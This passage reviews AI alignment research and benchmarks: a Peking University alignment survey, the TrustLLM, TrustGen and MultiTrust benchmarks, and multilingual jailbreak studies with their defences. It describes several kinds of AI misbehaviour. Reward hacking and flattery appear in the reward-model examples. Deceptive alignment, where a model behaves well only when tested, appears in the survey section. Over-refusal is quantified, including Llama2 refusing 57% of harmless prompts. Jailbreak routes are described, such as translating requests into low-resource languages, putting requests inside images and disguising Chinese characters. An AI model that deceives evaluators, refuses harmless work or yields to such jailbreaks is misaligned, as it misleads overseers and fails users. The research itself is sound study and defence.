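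The penalty is needed because the reward model makes mistakes, and a chatbot trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit them. Suppose the reward model scores a flattering answer 3 and an honest one 2, and training has made the flattering answer 20 times as likely while leaving the honest one unchanged. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so if $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and the flattering answer still scores higher, by 2.7 to 2. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the penalty is 1.5 and the honest answer scores higher. But a high $\beta$ also limits changes that people would welcome.

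Even honest annotators' comparisons can mislead a reward model, because they record which answer won but not by how much. The survey uses an example from Casper and colleagues (2023). One option is always worth 1. Another is worth 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest, so its average value is 4. The first option wins 60% of direct comparisons, so a reward model trained on them will rank it higher. This could lead the medicines chatbot to give bland advice that is never very useful.

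Annotators can also be wrong. The survey gives the hypothetical example of a system that writes mathematical proofs for a judge who can't detect a clever false one. Training rewards whatever convinces the judge, so the system may learn to write convincing false proofs. This is an example of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system on tasks that people can't check themselves. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides and a person decides which made the better case. Another is recursive reward modelling, which uses AI assistants trained on easier tasks to help people judge harder ones. Both depend on the assumption that judging with help is easier than doing the task.

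The second part of forward alignment deals with changes in a system's inputs. Suppose the company's annotators were all pharmacists. They approved only of correct answers, so "give correct advice" and "win the reader's approval" produced the same behaviour throughout training. If the chatbot learned to seek approval, the difference shows only after release, when it advises members of the public who can't check a dose as a pharmacist can. The survey calls this goal misgeneralization. A related problem arises when a system changes its own future inputs, as a recommendation service may do by shaping its users' tastes.

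One remedy is adversarial training, which researchers had earlier used to defend image classifiers. Testers write hostile or unusual questions, and the company adds them to the training data. This works best for attacks that somebody has thought of. Another remedy is to change the training procedure. Krueger's method, risk extrapolation, penalizes a model for doing much better on some groups of training data than on others, in the hope that a model with even performance will cope better with unfamiliar data. For this to work, the training data must vary enough to give some indication of what will change.

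Assurance starts before the chatbot is released and continues afterwards. Evaluators measure how often it gets doses wrong, and red-teamers try to get a recipe for poison out of it. They might find that it gives worse answers to people who seem poorly educated, a kind of behaviour that Perez and colleagues reported in language models in 2023. They also found that RLHF made models more likely to suggest seeking power, so training that improves one kind of behaviour can worsen another.

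Governance covers the decisions that testing can't settle. A regulator may require an outside audit, the company may delay the release, and an industry body may set a common standard for medical advice. In this case the company adds a requirement that accuracy not vary with a user's apparent education. It collects new comparisons in which annotators see badly spelled questions alongside polished ones, and the cycle begins again.

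### What the cycle assumes

Many alignment researchers instead divide the field into outer alignment, which means that the goal developers specified matches what they wanted, and inner alignment, which means that the system's behaviour matches the specified goal. Ji and colleagues report complaints that people use these terms inconsistently and that the division creates unnecessary problems. The survey's first two parts correspond roughly to outer and inner alignment, and it adds assurance and governance. This is sensible for a practical guide, because a developer can assign "test the system" to a team more easily than "achieve inner alignment". However, the cycle is a way to organize research, and the survey offers no experimental evidence that developers who follow it build safer systems.

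The cycle depends on backward alignment providing accurate information. A system that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass, and its developers would then revise the requirements based on a false result. The survey treats this possibility, called deceptive alignment, as a serious concern. It cites an experiment in which simulated organisms evolved to recognize when they were being evaluated and to reproduce more slowly until the evaluation ended, which made its result wrong even though no organism had a plan. It also cites Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that standard safety training failed to remove some hidden behaviours from language models.

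This is why interpretability is one of the four objectives. A researcher who could read a model's reasoning from its internal calculations would not have to rely on its behavior. The survey acknowledges that the tools are not good enough yet. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret, and methods that work on small models may not work on large ones.

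Another difficulty is that the group proposes repeating the cycle until the system is sufficiently aligned, but does not define a threshold. For the medicines chatbot, a company can set a maximum error rate and correct mistakes after release. It can't do that with a system that escapes human control on the first failure, and the group warns that control over advanced AI could be lost in a single step. It labels some of the properties that could lead to this loss of control as speculative, including a system's awareness of its own situation and long-term goals. The cycle is most convincing where mistakes are visible and reversible, as they usually are with chatbots.

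### Reception and later work

Early reactions on LessWrong were friendly but few. One reader called the survey "a grab bag of things" and praised its clear explanations of debate, recursive reward modelling, and penalizing side effects to discourage harmful behaviour. This reader enjoyed the survey's breadth, which is also its main weakness as an argument. It covers fairness, shutdown, social simulation and international governance in one scheme, so most topics get a paragraph or two and the authors seldom say which approaches they think will fail.

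The project's creators wanted its GitHub page to become a discussion forum, but it did not. By May 2025 the page had 133 stars, which are similar to bookmarks, but no open issues, and nobody had changed its files since 2 November 2023, the day after it was created. The page directs visitors to the project's website and the paper, so low activity on GitHub does not mean that few people read the survey. Concordia AI featured the survey prominently in its newsletter, but three of the authors were from Concordia AI. Acceptance by ACM Computing Surveys is better evidence of quality, since the journal sends articles to outside reviewers.

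Chinese researchers did not need foreign co-authors to survey this literature. Concordia AI reports that Tianjin University teams under Xiong Deyi released a survey on the alignment of language models on 26 September 2023 and another on their evaluation on 30 October, the day the Peking University paper appeared. The Tianjin alignment survey kept the division into inner and outer alignment. Like the Peking University survey, it covered scalable oversight and research on the internal workings of models, both central topics in Western alignment research. Foreign contributors to the Peking University survey therefore probably provided criticism of drafts and knowledge of the informal literature, rather than basic access to Western ideas.

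The Peking University students also added their own research to the survey as they revised it. The fourth version covers a method by Dai and colleagues (2024) for handling the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in RLHF. An annotator who must choose a single best answer may pick a helpful but risky one or a safe but useless one, and the reward model then mixes judgements of helpfulness and harm. The method borrows from safe reinforcement learning, in which a system maximizes reward within a limit on harm. The fourth version also describes a theory by Qiu and colleagues (2024) of how well a reward model's judgements extend to answers that annotators never saw, along with a reward model trained on tree-structured preferences. Juntao Dai and Tianyi Qiu both co-wrote the survey.

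A core of students at one university maintained the survey through six versions, and the foreign participants could contribute as much or as little as they liked. The survey did not need a government-backed secretariat like that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which Kwan Yee Ng later contributed.

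## TrustLLM and other trustworthiness benchmarks

The Peking University survey gathered ideas for making AI systems safe. *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang et al., 2024), which followed in January 2024, tried to measure how safe language models already were by giving 16 models the same tests and ranking the results. Lehigh University in Pennsylvania led the project, and the first version had 67 authors at 40 institutions. A revised version, *Position* (Huang, Sun et al., 2024), appeared later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna, with 71 authors at 45 institutions.

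Only one of the 45 institutions, the American-owned Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, is in China. None is in Hong Kong. TrustLLM therefore barely meets the definition of joint research used here.

### From eight principles to a score

The team reviewed 500 papers from the previous five years and drew eight principles from them. Six became dimensions of the benchmark. The team left out the other two, transparency and accountability, because it found them too difficult to test. It defines transparency as how much information about a system is available to the people who use it, and accountability as an obligation to justify one's conduct to an authority. Both depend largely on the developer, so questioning the model would reveal little about either.

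The six dimensions have 18 subcategories, which the team tested with more than 30 datasets, some from earlier research and some new. In the table, hallucination means making up facts, and sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

| Dimension | Subcategories | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Misinformation, hallucination, sycophancy, noticing false claims in a question | Models did much better with outside sources than from memory |
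| Safety | Jailbreaks, toxicity, misuse, exaggerated safety | Llama2-7b refused 57% of harmless prompts |
| Fairness | Stereotypes, disparagement, preference | GPT-4 was the best at recognizing stereotypes, with 65% accuracy |
| Robustness | Noisy input, unfamiliar kinds of input | After small changes to the input, answers were on average 88% to 98% similar in meaning |
| Privacy | Awareness, leakage | Nearly all models leaked some information from a collection of Enron emails |
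| Machine ethics | Implicit ethics, explicit ethics, awareness | Most models scored below 70% on fairly clear moral cases |

The test for exaggerated safety shows how a prompt becomes a score. An evaluator sends the model a request that sounds dangerous but is harmless. "How do I kill a Python process?" would be an example, since programmers "kill" a program when they stop it from running. The model may give the right command, or it may reply that it can't help anyone kill. The evaluator records whether it refused and repeats this for every prompt in the set. The score is the refuse-to-answer rate:

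$$\text{RtA} = \frac{\text{number of refusals}}{\text{number of prompts}}$$

Llama2-7b, a small open-weight model from Meta, refused 57% of the prompts it should have answered.

Identifying refusals is harder than the formula suggests. Depending on the task, TrustLLM uses scripts that search for set phrases, a trained classifier, or ChatGPT and GPT-4 as judges. A phrase search could mistake "I'm sorry your program has frozen. Type this command" for a refusal because it begins with an apology.

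Refusal is the right response in a jailbreak test, so a model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. Meta's three Llama 2 models leaned towards refusing too much. They ranked first, second and fourth of the 16 models at resisting jailbreaks, but none ranked in the top eight on exaggerated safety, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. Vicuna-33b showed the opposite pattern, ranking first at answering harmless requests but outside the top eight on jailbreaks. The team suspects that cautious models had memorized examples of dangerous prompts without learning to judge what a user intends.

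### What the rankings showed in early 2024

TrustLLM's broadest finding was that more capable models were generally more trustworthy. Its rankings often resembled general-ability leaderboards, and GPT-4 was among the best at both moral judgement and understanding language. Part of this link comes from the choice of tests, because asking a model to recognize a stereotype or classify an action as wrong also tests how well it reads English. A more capable model will therefore tend to score higher even if its developer has done no extra safety work. GPT-4 came only fifth on exaggerated safety, where reading ability matters less than a developer's caution.

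TrustLLM found that proprietary models were generally more trustworthy than open-weight ones, which worried the team because open-weight models spread easily. But Llama 2, an open-weight model, beat proprietary models on many tasks without an external filter, so open-weight models are not inevitably less trustworthy.

Three of the 16 models that TrustLLM tested were Chinese: Baidu's ERNIE, Baichuan-13b and ChatGLM2. They took the top three places on toxicity, and ERNIE came third on jailbreaks. All the tests were in English, even though two of the paper's authors worked in Beijing. TrustLLM warns that testing only in English may have biased the results for Chinese models. A Chinese partner could have helped write equivalent tests in Chinese, which would have shown whether these models behaved as well in the language most of their users speak.

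The team tested GPT-4 and, on some tasks, also used it to grade answers. They used AI grading partly because many models did not answer in the requested format, so simple scripts could not score them reliably. This was sensible, but GPT-4 may favour answers that resemble its own. The team also concedes that small changes in wording can alter a model's answers and that the tests cannot guarantee how a model behaves in the worst case. Tsinghua's 2017 defence had shown that worst-case performance can be far below the average.

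### TrustGen and the benchmark's later use

Developers release new models too often for anyone to keep building large test sets by hand. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, therefore replaced the fixed questions with TrustGen, a system that generates new ones. One module collects raw material, for example with an agent that browses the web. Another turns it into test cases, and a third varies their wording and context so that a score depends less on exact phrasing. However, two models evaluated months apart may not be tested on the same questions, which makes their scores harder to compare.

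TrustGen also covers image generators and models that take both images and text. Its results updated one of TrustLLM's main findings within about a year, because some open models now matched or beat the leading proprietary ones. Over-refusal was still common, and open systems still had unfixed vulnerabilities.

TrustLLM's categories have stayed useful longer than its rankings. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) uses them as the starting point for sorting 144 papers from six editions of TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language technology. The paper merges safety with machine ethics because their methods overlap, and adds explainability, which TrustLLM did not test. The benchmark's code, however, had not changed for almost a year as of June 2026, according to OpenTrain, a website that tracks the code behind AI papers.

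### Who did the work on TrustLLM

The conference version marks 16 of its 71 authors as having made a "major contribution". Lichao Sun of Lehigh and Yue Huang were the corresponding authors. Huang was a visiting student at Lehigh when the first version came out, as were Siyuan Wu, Qihui Zhang and Chujie Gao, who are also among the 16. The first version lists only Lehigh as the affiliation for all four, so a count by affiliation would miss any home university they may have had in China.

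The team did not mark Jindong Wang or Xing Xie, the two authors at Microsoft Research Asia, as major contributors. By its own account, then, nobody with a Chinese address made a major contribution.

The funding was also American. A Microsoft research award supported Sun and Huang. The US National Science Foundation and Lehigh also supported Sun and two Lehigh colleagues, and one author worked under a US Department of Energy contract at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The acknowledgements give no amounts and do not separate cash from model credits or computing. Microsoft was unusually involved in the project, since it employed four of the authors, two of them in Beijing, and funded some of the work.

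The author list may show who knows whom, and most of the people on it may have hardly worked together, since more than three-quarters of those listed don't have a mark. But some of the unmarked authors seem to have done real work. A passage on updating what a model knows cites "our recent work (Yu and Ji, 2023)", so one of them, probably Heng Ji of the University of Illinois, seems to have supplied it. The team also says it drew on expertise from fields such as cybersecurity and human–computer interaction, which a few students are unlikely to have had. The threshold for authorship is still unclear. Bo Li of the University of Chicago gave suggestions and feedback and was thanked in the acknowledgements.

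The unmarked authors mattered more to the project's later work. One was Michael Backes of CISPA, a German research centre, and by the conference version Wu, Gao and Qihui Zhang all listed CISPA as their affiliation. Another was Xiangliang Zhang of the University of Notre Dame. Yue Huang moved there, and the two became TrustGen's corresponding authors. Huang led that paper with Gao and Wu. The benchmark may have led to these moves, or earlier contacts may explain both the benchmark and the moves. Either way, these connections helped to keep the project going after its first paper.

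TrustGen, the successor to TrustLLM, lists 34 institutions, none in mainland China or Hong Kong, so it is not joint research between Chinese and Western groups.

### A survey led from Fudan

Fudan University in Shanghai also used mass authorship, but with a Chinese core and foreign partners. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025) reviewed attacks on large AI models and defences against them in *Safety at Scale*. They posted the first version in February 2025 and a sixth, which covers 706 papers, in April 2026. Between those dates, the journal Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security published the survey as a 230-page monograph.

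Fudan's survey is more like a security manual than the Peking University survey is. It covers six kinds of system, from image models to agents, and classifies the threats to each. Besides jailbreaks and backdoors, the threats include data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and energy-latency attacks, which make a model waste time and electricity.

The published monograph by Ma and colleagues has 48 authors. By first-listed affiliation, 17 are in mainland China, including 13 at Fudan, and three are in Hong Kong. Eighteen are at Western institutions, mostly in Australia and the United States. The other ten are in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Japan. The table compares the institutions involved in the four projects in this section, including MultiTrust, a benchmark made entirely within China.

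| Project | Led from | Mainland China | Hong Kong | Western | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM (conference version) | Lehigh | 1 | 0 | 43 | 1 |
| TrustGen | Notre Dame | 0 | 0 | 31 | 3 |
| Safety at Scale | Fudan | 5 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| MultiTrust | Tsinghua | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers at Fudan probably did most of the writing of Safety at Scale, although it lists 14 Western institutions and only seven Chinese ones. The first ten authors and the last are all at Fudan, and in this field junior researchers usually come first and the head of the group last. The two people whose email addresses the monograph prints are also at Fudan.

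Many of the foreign partners came through the first author, Xingjun Ma. Ma earned a doctorate at the University of Melbourne and was a postdoctoral researcher there, then taught at Deakin University, also in Australia, before joining Fudan. Six of the 18 Western authors are at those two universities, and the University of Melbourne still lists Ma as an honorary fellow. These working relationships predate the survey, which makes it less likely that the foreign partners are co-authors in name only.

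TrustLLM, TrustGen and Safety at Scale all list Neil Gong of Duke University and Chaowei Xiao of the University of Wisconsin–Madison as authors. Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua, who developed the momentum attack for the 2017 contest, is a co-author of the Fudan survey, as is Cihang Xie, whose team was the runner-up in that contest's defence track. The sceptic has a point here too, because people who appear on this many author lists can't have had a large part in every project.

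Foreign co-authors could still help a survey like this without writing much of it. One laboratory is unlikely to know 706 papers on six kinds of system equally well, and a specialist can quickly spot a missing defence or a misdescribed attack. Having foreign co-authors may also persuade Western readers to take a survey from Shanghai seriously.

### MultiTrust, a benchmark without foreign authors

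Chinese researchers also built a large benchmark on their own. In *MultiTrust*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 21 multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text. The 13 authors were at Tsinghua, Beihang University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the company RealAI and Pazhou Lab in Guangzhou. The paper names Yichi Zhang and Dong as project leaders. Zhu Jun, who had supervised Tsinghua's contest team in 2017, was a corresponding author with Dong.

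MultiTrust covers all of TrustLLM's dimensions except machine ethics, with 32 tasks and about 23,000 image-text pairs. The team adapted 20 datasets from existing ones and made eight from scratch. Some tasks test risks that images introduce. In one, the team turned a written jailbreak into an image resembling a screenshot, to test whether a model that refuses the typed request will comply with the same words in an image.

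Other tasks test whether pictures change how a model handles ordinary text. For example, an evaluator takes harmful written requests that a model refuses and resends each one, first with an unrelated picture, such as a beach, and then with one that matches its subject. The beach picture contains no information that should affect the answer, so if the refusal rate falls, adding pictures has made the model's safety training less effective.

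The team found that unrelated images made models behave less consistently, and relevant ones could make the risks worse. Training a language model to handle images could also undo some of its earlier alignment, so developers can't assume that starting from a well-aligned text model will produce a safe one. Open models had nearly caught up with proprietary ones on general benchmarks, but GPT-4V and Claude 3 were still clearly more trustworthy. This agrees with TrustLLM's finding from the same year, although the models and tests were different.

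A foreign co-author would probably not have added much to the design, but the project did depend on foreign technology. The team used GPT-4 to score some answers, GPT-4V to help create data and Stable Diffusion to generate images. Four of the models it tested were proprietary. Tsinghua's address in the paper also includes a joint machine learning centre with the German company Bosch. American companies could end some of these ties by cutting off API access from China.

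Like TrustLLM, MultiTrust had a successor. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) introduces MultiTrust-X, which keeps the same five dimensions and also examines ways to reduce the failures.

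## Jailbreak studies across languages

TrustLLM tested its 16 models only in English. In October 2023, three months before it appeared, two groups posted papers showing that the safety of a chatbot's answer could depend on the language of the question. One group worked mainly at the Singapore office of DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, and the other at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) and the Chinese company Tencent. Each group called its test set the first of its kind. Neither had a Western member, but Chinese and Western researchers used their test sets in joint papers in 2025 and 2026.

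### Why English safety training may not carry over

A language model learns most of its languages in pretraining, by predicting text from an enormous collection of web pages and other writing. Developers add most of the safety training afterwards, largely in English. This training is meant to teach the model to refuse harmful requests in general, but the model may learn something narrower, such as refusing requests that resemble the English ones it has seen. Such a model could understand a question in Bengali about making a weapon and answer it, because it hasn't learned to refuse in Bengali.

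English dominates pretraining too. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports that English made up 92.65% of the training data for GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, while Chinese, despite its huge number of speakers, made up only 0.10%. For Meta's Llama 2, the shares were 89.70% and 0.13%.

Some evidence for this explanation comes from the models' internal activity, which shows a characteristic signal when a model refuses a harmful English prompt. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili usually produced less than 10% of that signal, although the models seemed to represent the concepts involved. All four are African languages with little text online, so the signal may weaken less in Chinese or Italian.

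### Two test sets from 2023

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), by an Alibaba-led team, introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. The team took 300 of the requests from a set published by the American company Anthropic and 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The team sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, with more than 1% each, counted as high-resource. Arabic, Korean and Thai were in the middle, and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, with less than 0.1% each, were low-resource.

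The team sent the requests to ChatGPT and GPT-4 on their own, to represent ordinary users who happen to ask in their own language, and with an English jailbreak text already circulating online, to represent deliberate attackers. It translated the answers into English with Google Translate and used GPT-4 to classify them as safe, unsafe or invalid. In a smaller trial, GPT-4's classifications had agreed closely with those of human reviewers, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

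| Unsafe answers | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, plain request | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4, plain request | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| ChatGPT, with jailbreak | 72.1% | 81.9% | 81.5% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, with jailbreak | 28.3% | 40.2% | 37.1% | 44.8% |

The team's best-known finding is that low-resource languages produced about three times as many unsafe answers as high-resource ones. For plain requests, the ratio was 3.4 for ChatGPT and 2.8 for GPT-4. But much of the effect comes from Bengali, where 28.3% of ChatGPT's answers were unsafe. Without Bengali, ChatGPT's ratio falls to 1.9. Its unsafe rate in Swahili, 7.9%, was the same as in Vietnamese, and its rate in Thai was higher than in Swahili or Javanese, so scarce training text is only part of the explanation.

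Language mattered much less when prompts included the jailbreak text, because that text already worked on ChatGPT 72% of the time in English. An attacker can also try one language after another until one works. With plain requests, this succeeded for 44.8% of the prompts on ChatGPT and 27.3% on GPT-4. Yong, Menghini and Bach reported a higher figure for GPT-4 in the same year. Translation into low-resource languages raised their success rate from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

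Wang and colleagues' test set, XSafety, covers 14 categories of safety issues with 200 prompts each, in ten languages. Thirteen of the categories came from a Chinese test set, although *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) describes XSafety as a translation of English prompts. The team removed prompts specific to China, such as one about crime in particular Chinese cities, then paid professional translators $3,000 to correct the machine translations in two rounds. The translators changed 15.5% of the entries in the first round and 3.4% in the second.

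ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English prompts, 8.1% of the Chinese ones and 37.4% of the Bengali ones. It averaged 15.9% across the nine languages other than English. Llama 2, Google's PaLM 2 and the open-weight model Vicuna also did worse outside English.

Wang and colleagues left prompts from OpenAI and Anthropic out of XSafety because developers might already have trained their models on them. This is a possible flaw in MultiJail, since a model trained on its English prompts would look safer in English than it was. But ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses in English was almost as low on XSafety as on MultiJail, so such training probably doesn't explain much of the gap between languages.

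### How to count an unsafe answer

Take ChatGPT's answers to the 315 plain Bengali requests in MultiJail. The published percentages correspond to 89 unsafe answers, 200 safe ones and 26 invalid ones, which were irrelevant or made no sense. Deng and colleagues divide the unsafe answers by all answers:

$$\text{unsafe rate} = \frac{89}{89+200+26} = \frac{89}{315} = 28.3\%$$

This rule treats invalid answers as harmless. In their defence paper *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) count every answer except a meaningful refusal as a successful attack, which would raise the Bengali rate to 115 out of 315, or 36.5%. Leaving out invalid answers would give 89 out of 289, or 30.8%. The choice of rule changes the size of the gap between English and Bengali for ChatGPT, and reverses the gap for Vicuna, which had no specific safety training.

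| Model and language | Unsafe | Safe | Invalid | Invalid counts as harmless | Invalid counts as unsafe | Invalid left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, English | 2 | 313 | 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| ChatGPT, Bengali | 89 | 200 | 26 | 28.3% | 36.5% | 30.8% |
| Vicuna, English | 180 | 119 | 16 | 57.1% | 62.2% | 60.2% |
| Vicuna, Bengali | 74 | 6 | 235 | 23.5% | 98.1% | 92.5% |

Vicuna mostly produced nonsense in Bengali, which makes it less useful to Bengali speakers but is little help to anyone who wants to make a poison. The same problem affects a result in *MPO*, where Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, failed on 98.1% of the Swahili prompts. The team explains that the model's Swahili answers often had nothing to do with the question. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, so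 the model doesn't have to write anything.

Judges make mistakes as well, and they may make more of them in some languages. Let $p$ be the true share of unsafe answers, $s$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are unsafe in both English and Hindi, and the judge catches 90% of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of the safe English answers, the measured English rate is about 5.5%. If clumsy translation makes it flag 6% of the safe Hindi answers, the measured Hindi rate is 10.2%, almost twice the English rate, even though the true rates are equal.

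Wang and colleagues had two people label 4,000 answers from ChatGPT and Llama 2, and found that their automatic judge, ChatGPT itself, had overstated how many of ChatGPT's Hindi answers were unsafe. The judge rated 13.6% of them unsafe, while the people rated 9.3% unsafe. In English the two figures were 2.0% and 2.3%. Using human labels therefore reduced the gap between Hindi and English from 11.6 percentage points to 7.0. The team chose these annotators for their English, so these annotators may have relied on translations.

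More advanced models were not always better at judging whether answers were safe. In 100 cases where ChatGPT and GPT-4 disagreed about an answer, human annotators agreed with ChatGPT 76 times, mostly because GPT-4 had flagged a harmless answer as unsafe. Claude 3 flagged 85.1% of ChatGPT's answers as unsafe, while human annotators flagged 7.7%.

Errors in translating the prompts seem to matter less than translating the jailbreak text itself. When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations of the prompts with machine ones, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose only from 10.19% to 11.15%. Translating the jailbreak text out of English lowered the rate from 80.9% to 58.7%. The drop was steepest in low-resource languages, where the model probably looked safer because it no longer fully understood the instructions.

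*XTRUST* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used machine-translated questions to test whether models could tell legal acts from illegal ones. ChatGPT scored 86.5% in German, 2% in Russian and 0% in Korean. Guessing between two options would normally score above 0%, so a formatting fault or a tendency to always give the same answer is a more likely explanation than a complete inability to tell the two apart.

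### Which defences worked

The simplest defence was to tell the model to think in English and then answer in the user's language. Wang and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT with three difficult categories in four languages, and the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. It worked best in Russian (13.0% to 2.7%) and had little effect in Japanese (23.7% to 20.3%).

Deng and colleagues retrained ChatGPT. They created 50 English examples, 30% of them unsafe requests with suitable answers and the rest ordinary questions, and translated them into the other nine languages. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 10.2% to 4.0% on plain requests and from 80.9% to 60.0% on requests with the jailbreak text. The model also became less useful, as measured by its average score on two general language tests, which dropped from 46.7% to 41.4%, and to 35.3% when the training used only safety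 examples. The team suspects that the model learned to refuse too curtly and suggests training on fuller explanations.

*MPO* tries to carry a model's English caution over to other languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues measure how much more probable the model finds a safe answer than an unsafe one:

$$\mathrm{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_s|}\log \pi(y_s \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_u|}\log \pi(y_u \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_s$ the safe answer, $y_u$ the unsafe one and $\pi$ the model's probability for an answer. Dividing by $|y|$, the answer's length in tokens (the pieces of words that a model produces one at a time), keeps long answers from being penalized for their length. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali, so a token of the safe answer was on average about 4.9 times as probable as a token of the unsafe one in English, but only 1.04 times in Bengali.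 Attacks with the same prompts succeeded 9% of the time in English and 55% in Bengali.

Training then pushes the gap in each language towards the English gap for the same example, while keeping the model's internal representation of English nearly unchanged. On MultiJail, the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 31.9% to 6.0%, and the model's scores on general tests barely changed. Using the Bengali gap as the target instead raised the rate to 58.2%, so the method needs one language in which the model is already cautious. For Qwen2.5, Chinese was a better target than English. The attack success rate for that model fell only from 37.6% to 30.3%, mostly because its Bengali and Swahili were already so weak.

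*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns the instruction to think in English into a training method. The method runs two copies of one model. The "teacher" receives a request in both English and another language, such as Javanese, and reasons in English before answering in Javanese. The "student" receives only the Javanese version, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. Nobody has to write example answers in Javanese, so the method is attractive for languages with few annotators. The team reports that the method beat the existing defences, and that the ranking of methods held when GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 judged the answers again.

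### Newer models and tests in Chinese

The ChatGPT and GPT-4 results are now dated. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to 375 prompts in five other languages. It compares this with the 79% that Yong and colleagues measured on GPT-4 and interprets the difference as a benefit of two more years of multilingual safety training. The comparison is weak evidence of progress, since the models, prompts and judges all differ. With only 75 English prompts, the true rate of unsafe answers in English could be as high as about 4%.

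A single model's unsafe rate varies widely between tests. The *Translational Note* reports a rate of 10.7% for Llama-3.1-8B in Swahili, but Weixiang Zhao and colleagues measured 37.8%, 48.6% and 57% on three other sets of prompts.

Qwen3-8B, a later Alibaba model, averaged 21.7% on MultiJail before any extra training, according to Qin and colleagues. Its rate in Swahili was 94.9%, and it stayed above 94% with eight existing defences. The model's poor Swahili is a likely cause, as with Qwen2.5. Without Swahili, the average falls to 13.5%. The rate was about 10% for English and Chinese together, 9.5% for Thai and 22.2% for Bengali, so for this model the gap had closed in some languages but not others.

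These are small open-weight models, which researchers can run and retrain cheaply. The results therefore provide little evidence about the strongest proprietary models. But small models matter too, because companies run them on phones and in low-cost services.

Tests written in Chinese can find weaknesses that translated ones miss. Chinese internet users often disguise sensitive words with similar-sounding characters or other spellings that readers understand but keyword filters don't detect. *CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan et al., 2026) tested ten small Chinese models with such disguises and got unsafe answers between 31% and 47% of the time. Qwen3-8B had the lowest overall rate but still failed on 76% of the prompts about adult content, compared with 5% of those about privacy. Several models looked safe mainly because they also refused harmless requests.

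The team had to write many of the harmless requests from scratch, because a literal Chinese translation of an English phrase like "kill a child process" can lose the violent sound that made it a useful test.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes an earlier Chinese test, JailBench, which automatically expanded 540 harmful requests into 10,800 jailbreak prompts. In tests on 13 models, including ChatGPT, these prompts succeeded more often than those in previous Chinese benchmarks.

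Researchers at the University of Illinois, the University of Chicago and Fudan University jointly built *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 51,000 test items in 13 language settings, including Chinese. They used GPT-5 to extract rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions, each in its original language. They then generated test cases in that language without machine translation.

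BabelSafe mainly tests guard models, which screen the requests and answers of another model. The team asked five models whether each item broke a stated rule and kept only the items on which at least four agreed. Two of the five were Chinese, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and three were American. Human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average, so a guard model that disagrees with a label isn't always wrong. The team also trained its own guard model, BabelGuard, on part of the data. The larger version scored best on BabelSafe, as expected after that training, and also had the best average on six older test sets, including MultiJail and XSafety.

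BabelSafe does not cover Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, so it cannot settle the question that the 2023 studies raised. Its rules also vary by jurisdiction, so its Chinese and English scores measure compliance with different standards. This is more useful to a company that must obey local law than to a researcher who wants to compare languages.

Governments have tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese partner. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists the UK's AI Security Institute and participants from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the European Union and elsewhere. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a related exercise on agents, in which native speakers checked the translations, people checked the automatic verdicts, and the organizers used two judge models instead of one.

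### Interns, supervisors and shared data

Most of this research is Asian but not joint, since neither Hong Kong nor Singapore counts as Western here.

| Study | Institutions | Joint? |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, MultiJail | Alibaba and Nanyang Technological University (Singapore), Hupan Lab (Hangzhou), CUHK | No |
| Wang and colleagues, XSafety | CUHK, CUHK-Shenzhen, Tencent | No |
| Li and colleagues, XTRUST | Jilin University, HKUST (Guangzhou) | No |
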